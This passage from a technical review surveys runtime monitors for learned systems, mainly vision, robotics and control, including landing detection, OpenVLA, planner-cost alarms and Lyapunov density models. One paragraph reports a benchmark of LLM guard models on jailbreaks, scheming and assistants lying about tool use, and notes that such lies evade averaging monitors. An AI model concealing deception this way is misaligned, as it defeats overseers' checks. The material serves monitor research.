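Dario and colleagues compared the approaches on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a prediction as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked its position too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

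They built a simple monitor for each approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified range for a landing. The OOD monitor computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those the layer produced for correct detections in training.

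The first three columns of results are percentages of all test images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network values (out-of-model-scope) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
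| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct, so the OOD monitor and the position monitor did little better than chance at finding errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with less than half the false alarms.

Dario and colleagues point out that the gain from combining the three monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true of three monitors that rejected images at random. The combination caught about half the errors, but it rejected 41% of all images.

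The results were different for images degraded with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about one in 17. One possible reason is that this second monitor examines the network's detections, so it may have nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

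The OOD monitor rejected every image in five of the 15 degraded conditions. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the network was still right on 71%. But with the middle level of one kind of blur, the network's errors rose to 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer of them than random rejection at the same rate would have.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems. They accept high rejection rates for degraded images because such conditions are rare, but fog is common at some airports. They also judged each image separately. A landing produces a long series of images, and the test doesn't show how many wrong position estimates in a row would endanger the aircraft.

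*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a definition of model scope that can be applied without knowing the correct answer. It rejects a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. This could catch an image that looks normal and produces a confident answer for the wrong reasons. But a prediction can still be wrong when all the features are present.

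### How often does an unfamiliar scene make a robot fail?

*VLA-Scope* directly measures the link between unfamiliar conditions and failed tasks. The researchers ran the vision-language-action model OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks. They changed the background, camera position, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting position, with 200 runs for each kind of change.

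The robot failed in 649 of the 1,400 runs, or 46%. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera moved. Every combination of task and change produced both successes and failures, so knowing the task and the change was not enough to predict the outcome with certainty. The paper reports no failure rate for unaltered runs, so these figures don't show how many failures each change caused.

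An OOD detector examined the first image and instruction of each run. Its AUROC for telling altered inputs from normal ones was 0.945. It flagged all the runs with a moved camera, the change that caused the most failures, but only 61% of those with a new layout, the change that caused the fewest. Of the 1,184 altered runs it flagged, 51% failed, compared with 21% of the 216 it classified as normal. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore associated with a higher risk of failure, but an operator who stopped every flagged run would have stopped nearly as many successes as failures. The detector's training data also included examples of the same seven changes. A simpler detector, which used only normal inputs for reference and measured the distance to the nearest one, had an AUROC of 0.818.

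To predict failures, the researchers trained a second model on the outcomes of runs. Its inputs were the predicted kind of change, the size and steadiness of the robot's movements, how often the gripper switched between opening and closing, and a running average of OpenVLA's internal values. Runs lasted at most 220 actions, and the model's AUROC for failure was 0.69 after ten actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. With only the predicted kind of change as input, the AUROC was 0.67, so most of the useful evidence came from what the robot did after the run began.

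The model's alarms are less reliable than the AUROC suggests if the robot must stop at the first one. At the 60th action, the model's current estimate flagged 71% of the runs that would fail and 13% of those that would succeed. But by then the estimate had crossed the alarm level at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes. The full system also predicts failure only for inputs that the OOD detector flags, so it would have made no prediction for the 45 failures among the runs that the detector let through.

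In two simulated tasks, threading and fitting a nut, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) found that OOD detection combined with a learned failure detector worked better than either alone. The researchers attribute this to OOD detection identifying broadly unfamiliar states while the failure detector catches small errors at critical moments, such as a slightly misplaced grip. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a similar division for AI agents, on the grounds that an OOD alert indicates novelty and not necessarily a failure.

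### Unsafe conversations with language models

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found the same two problems in text, where harmless conversations can look unusual and unsafe ones can look familiar. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of the training data. With false alarms limited to 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model alone caught 38.8% of the unsafe ones on average. Adding two OOD scores raised this to 45.7%. The scores were perplexity, which measures how improbable a conversation's words are, and the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal values from those for safe conversations. Detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training,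 rose from 46% to 70%, and detection of scheming from 37% to 51%. But the combined monitor caught less than 3% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about using software tools or wrote insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that a lie about a tool contains only a few unusual words, so averaging over the conversation hides them. When they translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the data for that score cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate for unsafe conversations.

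## How can a monitor be tied to the performance of the controlled system?

A designer can tie a monitor to performance by giving it information that a likelihood score lacks, such as the model's prediction, the planner's costs or the errors that occurred. Each addition requires its own data, and only some of the resulting methods come with a guarantee.

### Scoring the prediction along with the input

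The likelihood of an input doesn't depend on what the model has to predict from it. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore score the input and the prediction together. They study models that predict physical quantities, such as how a fluid will move. A separate diffusion model learns the joint density of inputs and correct outputs from training examples. For a new input x, the prediction model produces an output ŷ, and the diffusion model then gives

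log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

The first term measures how familiar the input is, and the second how plausible the prediction is for that input. A low total is a warning. The method needs no correct answers during operation.

One example shows why the second term matters. The inputs are spread evenly between -1 and 1, and the target function changes slowly for negative inputs but oscillates rapidly for positive ones. A small network learned the slow half well but failed on the fast half. The input density is the same in both halves, so it can't be used to detect the failure. The joint density is concentrated near the curve in the slow half and spread over a wide area in the fast half, so the joint likelihood is lower where the network fails.

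The main tests used simulated waves, simulated fluid flows, satellite-based humidity data and brain scans with tumours. Raonic and colleagues counted an error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on a few training examples. The AUROC for separating large errors from small ones averaged 0.945 over five datasets, ranging from 0.808 for the brain scans to 0.999 for one set of flows. In the humidity test, a model trained on South American data forecast 12 hours ahead. Its forecasts over Africa and Asia were poor, and their joint likelihoods all fell below the alarm threshold.

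In plots, the model's error correlates clearly with the joint likelihood of its input and prediction. On a mixture of fluid flows, the likelihood of the input alone did not correlate with error. Flows built from sine waves had the highest input likelihoods, although the model's errors on them were large. Other scores computed from the same joint diffusion model averaged 0.906 to 0.927. Most of the joint likelihood's lead over the best of these scores came from the mixture of flows, so including the prediction probably matters more than the exact choice of score.

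Raonic and colleagues also derive an approximate bound,

log(error) ≤ α log ε - log p(x, ŷ) + a small term,

where ε is the model's average error and α is a positive constant. They call the relation heuristic, and it should not be treated as a guarantee. The derivation assumes that the model generalises well and that the density never exceeds 1, which depends on the units. The bound also works in one direction only. A high likelihood implies a small error, but a low likelihood is compatible with an error of any size. With about 64 correct answers from the new conditions, an operator can fit a curve that estimates the size of the error from the likelihood.

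This method would not help with a weakened heater, because it scores the prediction, not the observed outcome. The learned model still predicts 0.4x for the heated room, and the density model still gives that prediction the highest density for the current state, so the second term stays at its best value. The average score rises only as much as the state-density score does, from 0.50 to 0.73 nats.

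### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

A self-driving vehicle's forecast of other road users can be wrong without making its own plan any worse. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) identifies the harmful forecasting errors by passing errors through the planner's cost function. The function's value rises when, for example, a collision becomes more imminent or the vehicle comes too close to someone.

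The monitor works in three steps:

1. It draws M sample paths for each nearby road user from the predictor and computes the planner's cost for each sample at each future moment.
2. When that moment arrives, it computes the cost again from the positions that everyone actually reached.
3. It raises an alarm if this observed cost is at least as high as M - n of the predicted costs, where the designer chooses n.

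Suppose the predictor expects a nearby car to stay in its lane. If the car turns into the vehicle's path, the observed cost exceeds the predicted costs and the monitor raises an alarm. If the car turns away instead, the forecast is just as wrong, but the cost falls and the monitor raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm if the predictor correctly forecast a dangerous turn, because the planner could already allow for it.

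The method requires the planner's cost function, but not recorded failures or changes to the predictor. The planner already computes the predicted costs, so the monitor adds less than 0.1 milliseconds.

Farid and colleagues want an alarm exactly when the observed cost is in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. They prove bounds on how often a decision based on samples from that distribution is wrong. With p = 5% and 59 samples, an alarm that requires the observed cost to exceed all 59 has a false alarm rate of at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%, but the bound on its miss rate is 95.1%. The two bounds always add up to 100% because they have to cover an observed cost right at the edge of the top 5%, where it is hard to tell from samples which side the cost is on. A cost far above the edge is much easier to detect.

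One test used 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, labelled by hand without looking at costs or likelihoods. Only 3.5% contained a harmful forecasting error.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked planner cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Two older tests for worsening cost | 0.932 and 0.912 | 18.5% and 10.6% | 5.8% and 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
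| Likelihood of the observed path | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Each detector's rates are for its best threshold, chosen using the labels. The older cost-based tests performed almost as well as the new one, so most of the improvement over likelihood comes from using the cost at all. Because harmful errors were rare, most alarms would be false even with the best detector. In 1,000 stretches, that detector would catch 32 of 35 harmful errors and raise 81 false alarms.

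When Farid and colleagues set the threshold from theory alone to keep misses below 5%, the detector missed 13.9%. The bound applies to costs in the top 5%, but the people labelling the data also counted milder cases as harmful. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%. In separate recordings of people driving without collisions, the likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of stretches and the cost-based detector flagged about 6%.

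The same idea works in the heated room, where the cost is the squared deviation from the target and the alarm sounds when the observed cost is in the top 5% of the predicted costs. This flags 5% of steps in normal operation, about 8% with the half-strength heater, and about 4% with the double-strength heater, which improves control. A transition-score threshold set at the 95th percentile instead flags more steps with the double-strength heater (8%) than with the half-strength one (6%).

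### Counting only well-performing states as normal

Performance can also determine which data the monitor learns from. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, simulated robots that can use either a slow planner, which compares hundreds of candidate trajectories at each step, or a fast neural network trained to imitate the planner. A detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the robot's encoded state and a set of normal states, and the planner takes over when the distance is large.

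One study compared two definitions of a normal state. In the "theoretical" mode, every state that the network visits in trial runs is normal. In the "reward-gated" mode, a state is normal only if the network's reward there is at least the planner's average reward at the same step of the task. Neither mode comes with a guarantee, and the reward-gated mode needs rewards and planner runs to build the detector, though not to operate it.

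The results below compare the two modes at thresholds that give them similar computing times or similar success. The DMControl results are total rewards, and the other three are success rates.

| Tasks | Network alone | Planner alone | Theoretical mode | Reward-gated mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (moving bodies) | 623, 1.6 ms | 820, 27.3 ms | 785, 6.5 ms | 744, 6.4 ms |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 87%, 2.5 ms | 84%, 26.9 ms | 85%, 12.2 ms | 85%, 10.0 ms |
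| MyoSuite (muscle-driven limbs) | 35%, 3.6 ms | 40%, 35.5 ms | 37%, 22.6 ms | 39%, 15.7 ms |
| ManiSkill2 (object handling) | 19%, 10.7 ms | 65%, 45.9 ms | 47%, 23.3 ms | 43%, 25.6 ms |

Goh and colleagues suggest that reward gating sets a more precise threshold and avoids unnecessary planning. The results on Meta-World and MyoSuite fit this, but the planner adds little on those tasks. On MyoSuite, simply using the planner at every tenth step gave 40% success in 6.6 milliseconds. On the two sets of tasks where the planner clearly helps, the theoretical mode did at least as well as reward gating, although the uncertainty on ManiSkill2 is large.

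Even with reward gating, the score in operation still measures distance from past states. If the reward in the heated room is the negative squared deviation from the target, only the 68% of states within 0.109 degrees of the target would count as normal. A Gaussian fitted to these states has a standard deviation of 0.059 degrees, so raising the target by one degree would produce a score of about 144 nats, instead of 42 without gating. The monitor would react even more strongly to a harmless change, because the rewards used to build it refer to the old target.

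### Testing whether errors have increased

If the correct answers become available after the predictions, a monitor can test performance directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) monitors a model's risk, which is its average loss, such as its error rate. Any shift that leaves the risk within a chosen tolerance counts as benign.

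The operator first uses labelled examples from normal conditions to compute an upper confidence bound U on the original risk. In deployment, each new label updates a lower confidence bound L on the current risk. The alarm sounds when

L > U + tolerance.

Suppose a model identifies faults in a cooling plant, its original error rate has an upper bound of 7%, and the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The alarm sounds once the data show, with the chosen confidence, that the error rate in deployment is above 12%.

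The lower bound here is valid at all times together, like the martingale tests, whereas an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. If the risk never rises beyond the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the form of the shift, but the examples must be independent and the loss must be bounded. A squared temperature error would need a cap, because one enormous error could otherwise dominate the average. Labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

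In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit classifier images that they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line. With the tolerance set at 10%, only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm, although they arguably look the least altered to a person. In another test, the model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was whether the set left out the correct one. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised the loss enough to trigger an alarm. A detector of unfamiliar images could reasonably have flagged all of these changes.

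If conditions can change during deployment, the guarantee concerns the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance can mask a recent decline. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for nine months and then jumps to 25%. The average takes another three months to pass 10%, even if every label arrives at once. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/δ steps.

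Testing performance directly can also be slow when the loss varies a lot. In the heated room, the half-strength heater raises the mean squared error by 45%. Suppose the operator tolerates an increase of 20% and requires the average to be three standard errors above that limit before raising an alarm. Allowing for the correlation between successive temperatures, a test that starts when the fault does needs roughly 1,500 steps, or five days at five minutes per step. The CUSUM designed for this fault needs about 130 steps, but it responds to the fault even if the operator would accept the loss of performance.

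### Using fewer labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a deployed model's error rate from a few true labels and many synthetic labels produced by a second model. The method first computes the error rate against the synthetic labels, then corrects it using examples that have both kinds of label.

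Suppose the error rate on a large unlabelled sample is 18% according to synthetic labels. On a small labelled sample, it is 20% according to the synthetic labels and 30% according to the true labels. The synthetic labels appear to understate the error rate by ten percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 28%. This estimate is right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor. Poor labels only make it noisier, and the method gives them less weight when past data show that they help little. The limit on false alarms is therefore the same as for the fully labelled test, provided that the labelled examples are representative of the unlabelled ones.

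In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples arrived at each step, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for most practical uses. They gradually added noise to photographs, and the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels did not raise an alarm during the experiment.

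The second test monitored a small language model as its questions became harder. The risk passed the limit at step 280, but the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better synthetic labels brought the average alarm forward, from step 509 with a much smaller labelling model to step 450 with GPT-4.1. This gain is useful but modest, since most of the delay remained.

### Disagreement between models

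Some correct answers arrive too late to be useful, or never arrive. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a monitor for classifiers that uses disagreement between models as a substitute for those answers. The last layer of the network learns a distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output, so the monitor can sample many slightly different sets of predictions.

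To calibrate D3M, the designer repeatedly draws a small batch of normal inputs not used in training. For each batch, D3M samples many sets of predictions, computes the share of inputs on which each set disagrees with the main model, and records the largest share. In deployment, it does the same for a batch of new inputs. For a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the largest share is above the 90th percentile of the calibration values. D3M needs neither labels nor the original training data in deployment.

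Nguyen and colleagues tested three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected from batches of 10 or 50 inputs. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, must retrain models in deployment and needs access to the training data.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, new hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% |
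| CIFAR-10 photographs, newly collected set | 40% | 74% | 83% |
| Microscope slides, new hospital | 89% | 99% | 96% |

D3M was less reliable from run to run. Its detection rate on the heart data with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. These tests can't show whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, because all three shifts in them are harmful.

A test on hospital records compared D3M's alarms with the accuracy of a classifier that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the classifier was trained on records from before 2018, its accuracy hardly changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When it was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then given a growing share of older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the shift. These results on realistic data are encouraging, but the theoretical guarantees for both harmful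 and harmless shifts depend on assumptions about how the data change.

### Predicting a breach of a safety limit

When the main concern is a specific safety limit, a monitor can forecast whether the system will breach it. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) write the limit in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that apply over time. Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if the system meets the requirement. A larger value means a wider margin. If the heated room must stay within two degrees of its target for the next five steps, the robustness value is two minus the largest deviation in those steps.

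The first example is a cart balancing a pole. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. Changing the gravity or the pole often made the likelihood of the motion fall sharply while the robustness value stayed high.

A learned model predicts the system's future path, from which the monitor computes the robustness value. The model can be wrong in new conditions, so the monitor adds a range around the prediction using adaptive conformal prediction. Let δ be the share of outcomes that may fall outside the range. After each outcome, the monitor updates its working value of δ with

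δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ - e(t)),

where γ is a small constant and e(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not. A miss lowers the working value, which widens the next range. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers it by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

This procedure guarantees that the share of misses approaches δ over time, whatever happens to the data. With these settings, the share is within 96/T of δ after T steps, which is almost ten percentage points after 1,000 steps and almost one after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses could all occur just after a shift, when a correct forecast matters most.

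Wider ranges also produce more false alarms. To limit these, Lin and colleagues add prediction models for new conditions as the system runs and choose among them. They tested the method on simulated collisions between a small car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving ones. They report that it predicts most violations in good time and recovers some of the precision lost to the wider ranges. The method assumes the monitor knows the system's state, the map and the obstacles without error, so it doesn't cover sensor faults.

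Forecasts several steps ahead can also be slow to reveal that a model is out of date. In the earlier reversed-heater example, the room passes its two-degree limit on the ninth step. Suppose a monitor uses the old model to forecast the largest deviation over the next five steps, then adds the largest error among its completed forecasts. It can't check its first forecast until the fifth step, and its alarm sounds on the eighth, one step before the breach. A monitor that uses the transition score sounds its alarm on the fourth step because it checks every prediction immediately.

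### A harmless change and a harmful one

The table compares a harmless change in the heated room, raising the target by one degree, with a harmful one, the half-strength heater on a mild day. It assumes that the learned dynamics model stays accurate at the new target and that the safety limit stays two degrees from the target.

| Method | Information needed in operation | Target raised | Heater at half strength |
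|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood of input and prediction | Inputs and predictions | Alarm at nearly every step | Almost no response |
| Ranked planner cost | Predicted and observed costs | 5% of steps flagged, as in normal operation | 8% of steps flagged |
| Distance from high-reward states | Inputs | Alarm at nearly every step | Almost no response |
| Sequential test of risk | Observed losses | No alarm, apart from the permitted false alarms | Alarm after about 1,500 steps |
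| Disagreement between models | Inputs and several predictions | Alarm only if the models disagree at the new target | Almost no response |
| Forecast of a safety breach | States and a safety limit | No alarm | No alarm, because no breach is likely |

The ranked cost changes in the right direction, but 8% is too close to 5% for a single alarm to be strong evidence, so the monitor would have to add up results over many steps. The safety forecast correctly raises no alarm in either case, since a weak heater leaves the room well inside the limit. An operator who also cares about comfort or energy needs a second monitor for those.

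### Why unlabelled data can't reveal every harmful change

A method without labels raises alarms based only on the inputs. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, the chance of an alarm stays at the false alarm rate, however harmful the change is. Adding the model's predictions or the disagreement between models doesn't help, because the same inputs produce the same predictions and disagreement.

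Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among hospital patients whose records look the same as before. A model that predicts deaths from those records will overestimate them, and the error can't be detected from the records alone. The same problem can arise when the inputs change. Two hospitals might both start to admit older patients, with identical records at each, while the model's predictions stay accurate at one and become wrong at the other. A method that uses only the records will give the same result for both hospitals, so it will either miss the harmful shift or raise a false alarm for the harmless one.

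Monitors that don't use labels need an assumption that connects the inputs to the errors. One common assumption is that the correct answer for a given input never changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier label-free risk monitors instead assume that the deployed model's confidence is well calibrated, which is hard to verify.

In control, the next state serves as a label for the dynamics model, so the recorded transitions contain evidence of a weak heater but not of a change in what people want. If new occupants prefer the room one degree warmer and nobody changes the setting, every temperature, command and prediction will look normal. The mean squared error measured against their preference will be 1.01 instead of 0.0119, and the monitor can detect this only if someone reports it.

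## What can the system do with the score while it runs?

A controller can use the score to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states, if it has a way to predict where each action leads. The score can also set off an alarm that makes the system change its behaviour, for example by stopping, but the alarm must come early enough for the change to work.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

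Requiring a minimum density for each state and action may not keep a system in familiar conditions, because the rule ignores what the system can do next. Suppose a controller may choose only actions whose density under the training data is at least 0.10. Action A has a density of 0.20, but every action available after it has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.12, and the system can then keep choosing actions with a density of 0.15. The rule permits both A and B. If the controller picks A because it earns more reward, its next action will be unlike the training data whatever it chooses.

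In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) propose a different limit. Their model gives each pair of state and action a value G, the highest negative log-density the system will encounter from then on if it makes the best possible choices later.

| Action | Score now | Score afterwards | G | Density limit (2.30 nats) | Lyapunov density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 nats | 4.61 nats | 4.61 nats | Permitted | Rejected |
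| B | 2.12 nats | 1.90 nats | 2.12 nats | Permitted | Permitted |

Checking the density over a longer plan only postpones the problem. Kang and colleagues show this with a player on a number line who starts at 0, moves one place left or right at each turn, and earns a reward for moving right. The recorded games go left and right equally often, and none that starts to the right turns back. At the left end, players always stood still, but at the right end each tried a different random action, so every action there is rare. If the right end is ten moves away, a controller that checks ten moves ahead finds ten familiar moves, goes right, and ends up where every action is unfamiliar. For any planning horizon, some line is long enough to cause this failure, even if the controller knows the dynamics and the density perfectly.

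### The recursion and its guarantee

Let E(s, a) be the negative log-density of taking action a in state s, and let f(s, a) be the next state. The value G then satisfies

G(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }.

The minimum represents the best next choice, and the maximum keeps the worst score so far. A program computes G by starting with G = E and applying the formula repeatedly. Each pass takes one more future step into account. For action A above, the first pass raises G from 1.61 to 4.61.

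The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. A control Lyapunov function gives every state a number that the controller can always keep from rising. G has the same property, because the formula ensures that some next action has a value no higher than the current one. The invariance theorem follows from this property. If G is at most -log c now, the controller can keep it at or below -log c forever, and because G is never lower than E, the density stays at or above c at every step. Kang and colleagues also show that, under a continuity condition, the G defined here permits the largest possible set of states and actions with this guarantee.

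How much of the familiar region this set includes depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues simulated a system that spirals away from its resting point unless a controller stabilises it. With data from random commands centred on zero, the system could remain at high density only in a very small region near the resting point. With data from a noisy stabilising controller, most of the high-density region remained usable. In the heated room, deviations fade by themselves, so G would usually equal the ordinary score. The difference between the two scores matters most when a mistake can't be undone, as when a car approaches a wall too fast to stop.

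The theorem assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. The heated room has Gaussian noise, so a large enough disturbance will eventually push its state below any density limit, whatever the controller does. The guarantee also applies only to the dynamics used to compute G. If the heater weakens, the later commands that G relies on will no longer have the effect they had in the data.

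In practice, the designer trains a normalizing flow to estimate the density, one network to estimate G, and another to choose the action with the lowest G. All three learn from recorded transitions, without a simulator. Training also includes a term that counteracts underestimating G for actions missing from the recordings.

The recursion can multiply later values by a discount factor below 1, which simplifies the error analysis but weakens the limit. With a factor of 0.9, a density of 0.01 seven steps ahead counts as 0.9⁷ × 4.61 = 2.20 nats, which is within the limit of 2.30, although the undiscounted 4.61 nats would exceed it.

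### Planned reward and real reward

A planner that relies on a learned model tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Kang and colleagues bound the resulting gap between planned and real reward. The bound grows with the number of steps and with the errors in the learned density and in G, and it shrinks as the density limit gets stricter.

The bound requires the learned log-density to be within a fixed distance of the true one everywhere, and the density limit to be high enough. It also requires the error in the predicted reward to grow no faster than ε/√p as data become rarer, where p is the density and ε is a constant. Even then, the bound guarantees only that a good sequence of later actions exists, and the controller still has to find it. The "planned" reward is a sum of one-step predictions from the states that the system actually reaches, so the bound doesn't cover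 a long plan made entirely in advance.

The formula as printed can't be right for small errors. With one step, a perfect density model, a perfect G, ε = 0.01 and a density limit of 0.2, all its conditions hold, but it gives an upper bound of -6.6 on the gap, which can't be negative. A simpler bound follows from the assumption about reward errors. If the density never falls below c, each step's error is at most ε/√c. For ε = 0.01 and c = 0.10, this is 0.032 per step, or at most 0.63 over 20 steps.

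### A hopper that falls over or stands still

Kang and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. A hopping robot had to reach a target position, a spacecraft had to land on a chosen pad, and a program had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140 by giving insulin. The datasets held 1 million to 8.5 million transitions. At each step, a planner sampled at least 1,000 random actions, discarded those that broke the limit, and took the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remained, a trained backup policy chose the action that best satisfied the limit.

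The hopper's results depended strongly on how strict the limit was. With a loose limit, the planner exploited errors in its model and the hopper fell over. With a strict limit, the hopper stood still, which was familiar behaviour but didn't complete the task. With a limit in between, it hopped to the target.

The Lyapunov density model gave better results on all three tasks than a plain density limit, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, or no limit. This held both at each method's best threshold and in total over a range of thresholds. Without a limit, the planner rarely succeeded.

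Some details of the tests favoured the new method. For the hopper and the spacecraft, Kang and colleagues labelled the states in which a run had ended early as having very low density before they trained G. This gave G direct information about failures that the plain density limit apparently lacked. The planner also planned only one step ahead, the minimum, so the plain density limit could not account for later steps. The glucose test did not use these labels, so it is a fairer comparison, although its state has only two quantities.

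In the heated room, the equivalent of standing still is failing to follow a new target. A room one degree above the old target scores about 42 nats, so any reasonable limit on the density of states would stop the controller from making this harmless change. An alarm would at least let the operator decide whether to allow it.

### A safety filter for Jenga

A safety filter checks each action that a controller or a person proposes and replaces the action only if it would make failure unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one for robots that see through cameras. The filter uses a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change with the robot's actions.

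The filter's recursion has the same structure as the one for G, with a safety margin in place of the density:

V(z) = min{ margin(z), max over a of V(next state) }.

Here z is the compressed state, and the margin is negative when the state is a failure. V is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts optimally from now on, so a negative V means it can no longer avoid failing. (In training, the formula also includes a discount.) If V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep V high chooses the action. The filter doesn't depend on the task, so it can protect a robot that a person is steering.

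A filter of this kind can miss a type of failure that is absent from the world model's training data. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car and a forbidden area that no training run had entered. When the model predicted the result of driving in, its images showed the car jumping from the forbidden area to a safe place, so the filter would have classified the drive as safe.

Seo and colleagues treat a transition as a failure whenever the world model is too uncertain about it. They train an ensemble to predict the next compressed state and measure uncertainty by how much its members disagree. The ensemble receives the action as well as the state, because a wrongly predicted state can look normal. They set the uncertainty threshold with conformal prediction on whole normal trajectories, which limits false alarms but not missed detections.

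In the hardware test, a person steered a robot arm to play Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data contained few of the ways the tower can fall. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected hazards in advance and replaced risky actions with safe, familiar ones. The filter's score is ensemble disagreement, so the result supports using unfamiliarity to restrict actions but doesn't test a likelihood score.

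### Models that respond too weakly to actions

A filter can reject a bad action only if the action raises the score. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) found that the score may not rise when a learned model underestimates what an action does. The model's predictions then stay inside the region the detector accepts while their errors grow.

They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that steers around an obstacle at constant speed. The recordings contained no collisions. In many of them the car passed close to the obstacle, but the steering commands there varied little, because most others would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle, although its real effect is the same everywhere. It predicted nearly the same next state for a safe command and a dangerous one, and both predictions resembled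 the recordings.

In the heated room, the predicted state can be far from the real one. Suppose the command varies so little in the log that the model learns an effect of 0.1 degrees per unit instead of 0.5. From x = 0, the model predicts that the command u = 2 will cause a deviation of 0.2 degrees, but the real deviation is 1.0. The predicted state scores 1.7 nats, well below the threshold of 3.3 nats that would flag 1% of normal readings, while the real state would score 42 nats. With this model, a filter that scores only the predicted state accepts commands up to 2.8, the largest of which would move the room by 1.4 degrees.

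Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for scores computed from the predicted next state. Suppose that, near a recorded command, changing the command by one unit changes the real outcome by at least m and the prediction by at most L, with L less than m. At a distance d from the recorded command, the error is then at least (m - L)d minus the error at the recorded command. L and the score's sensitivity to the prediction limit how fast the score can rise. If L is small enough, a range of commands will have errors above a given level but scores below the threshold.

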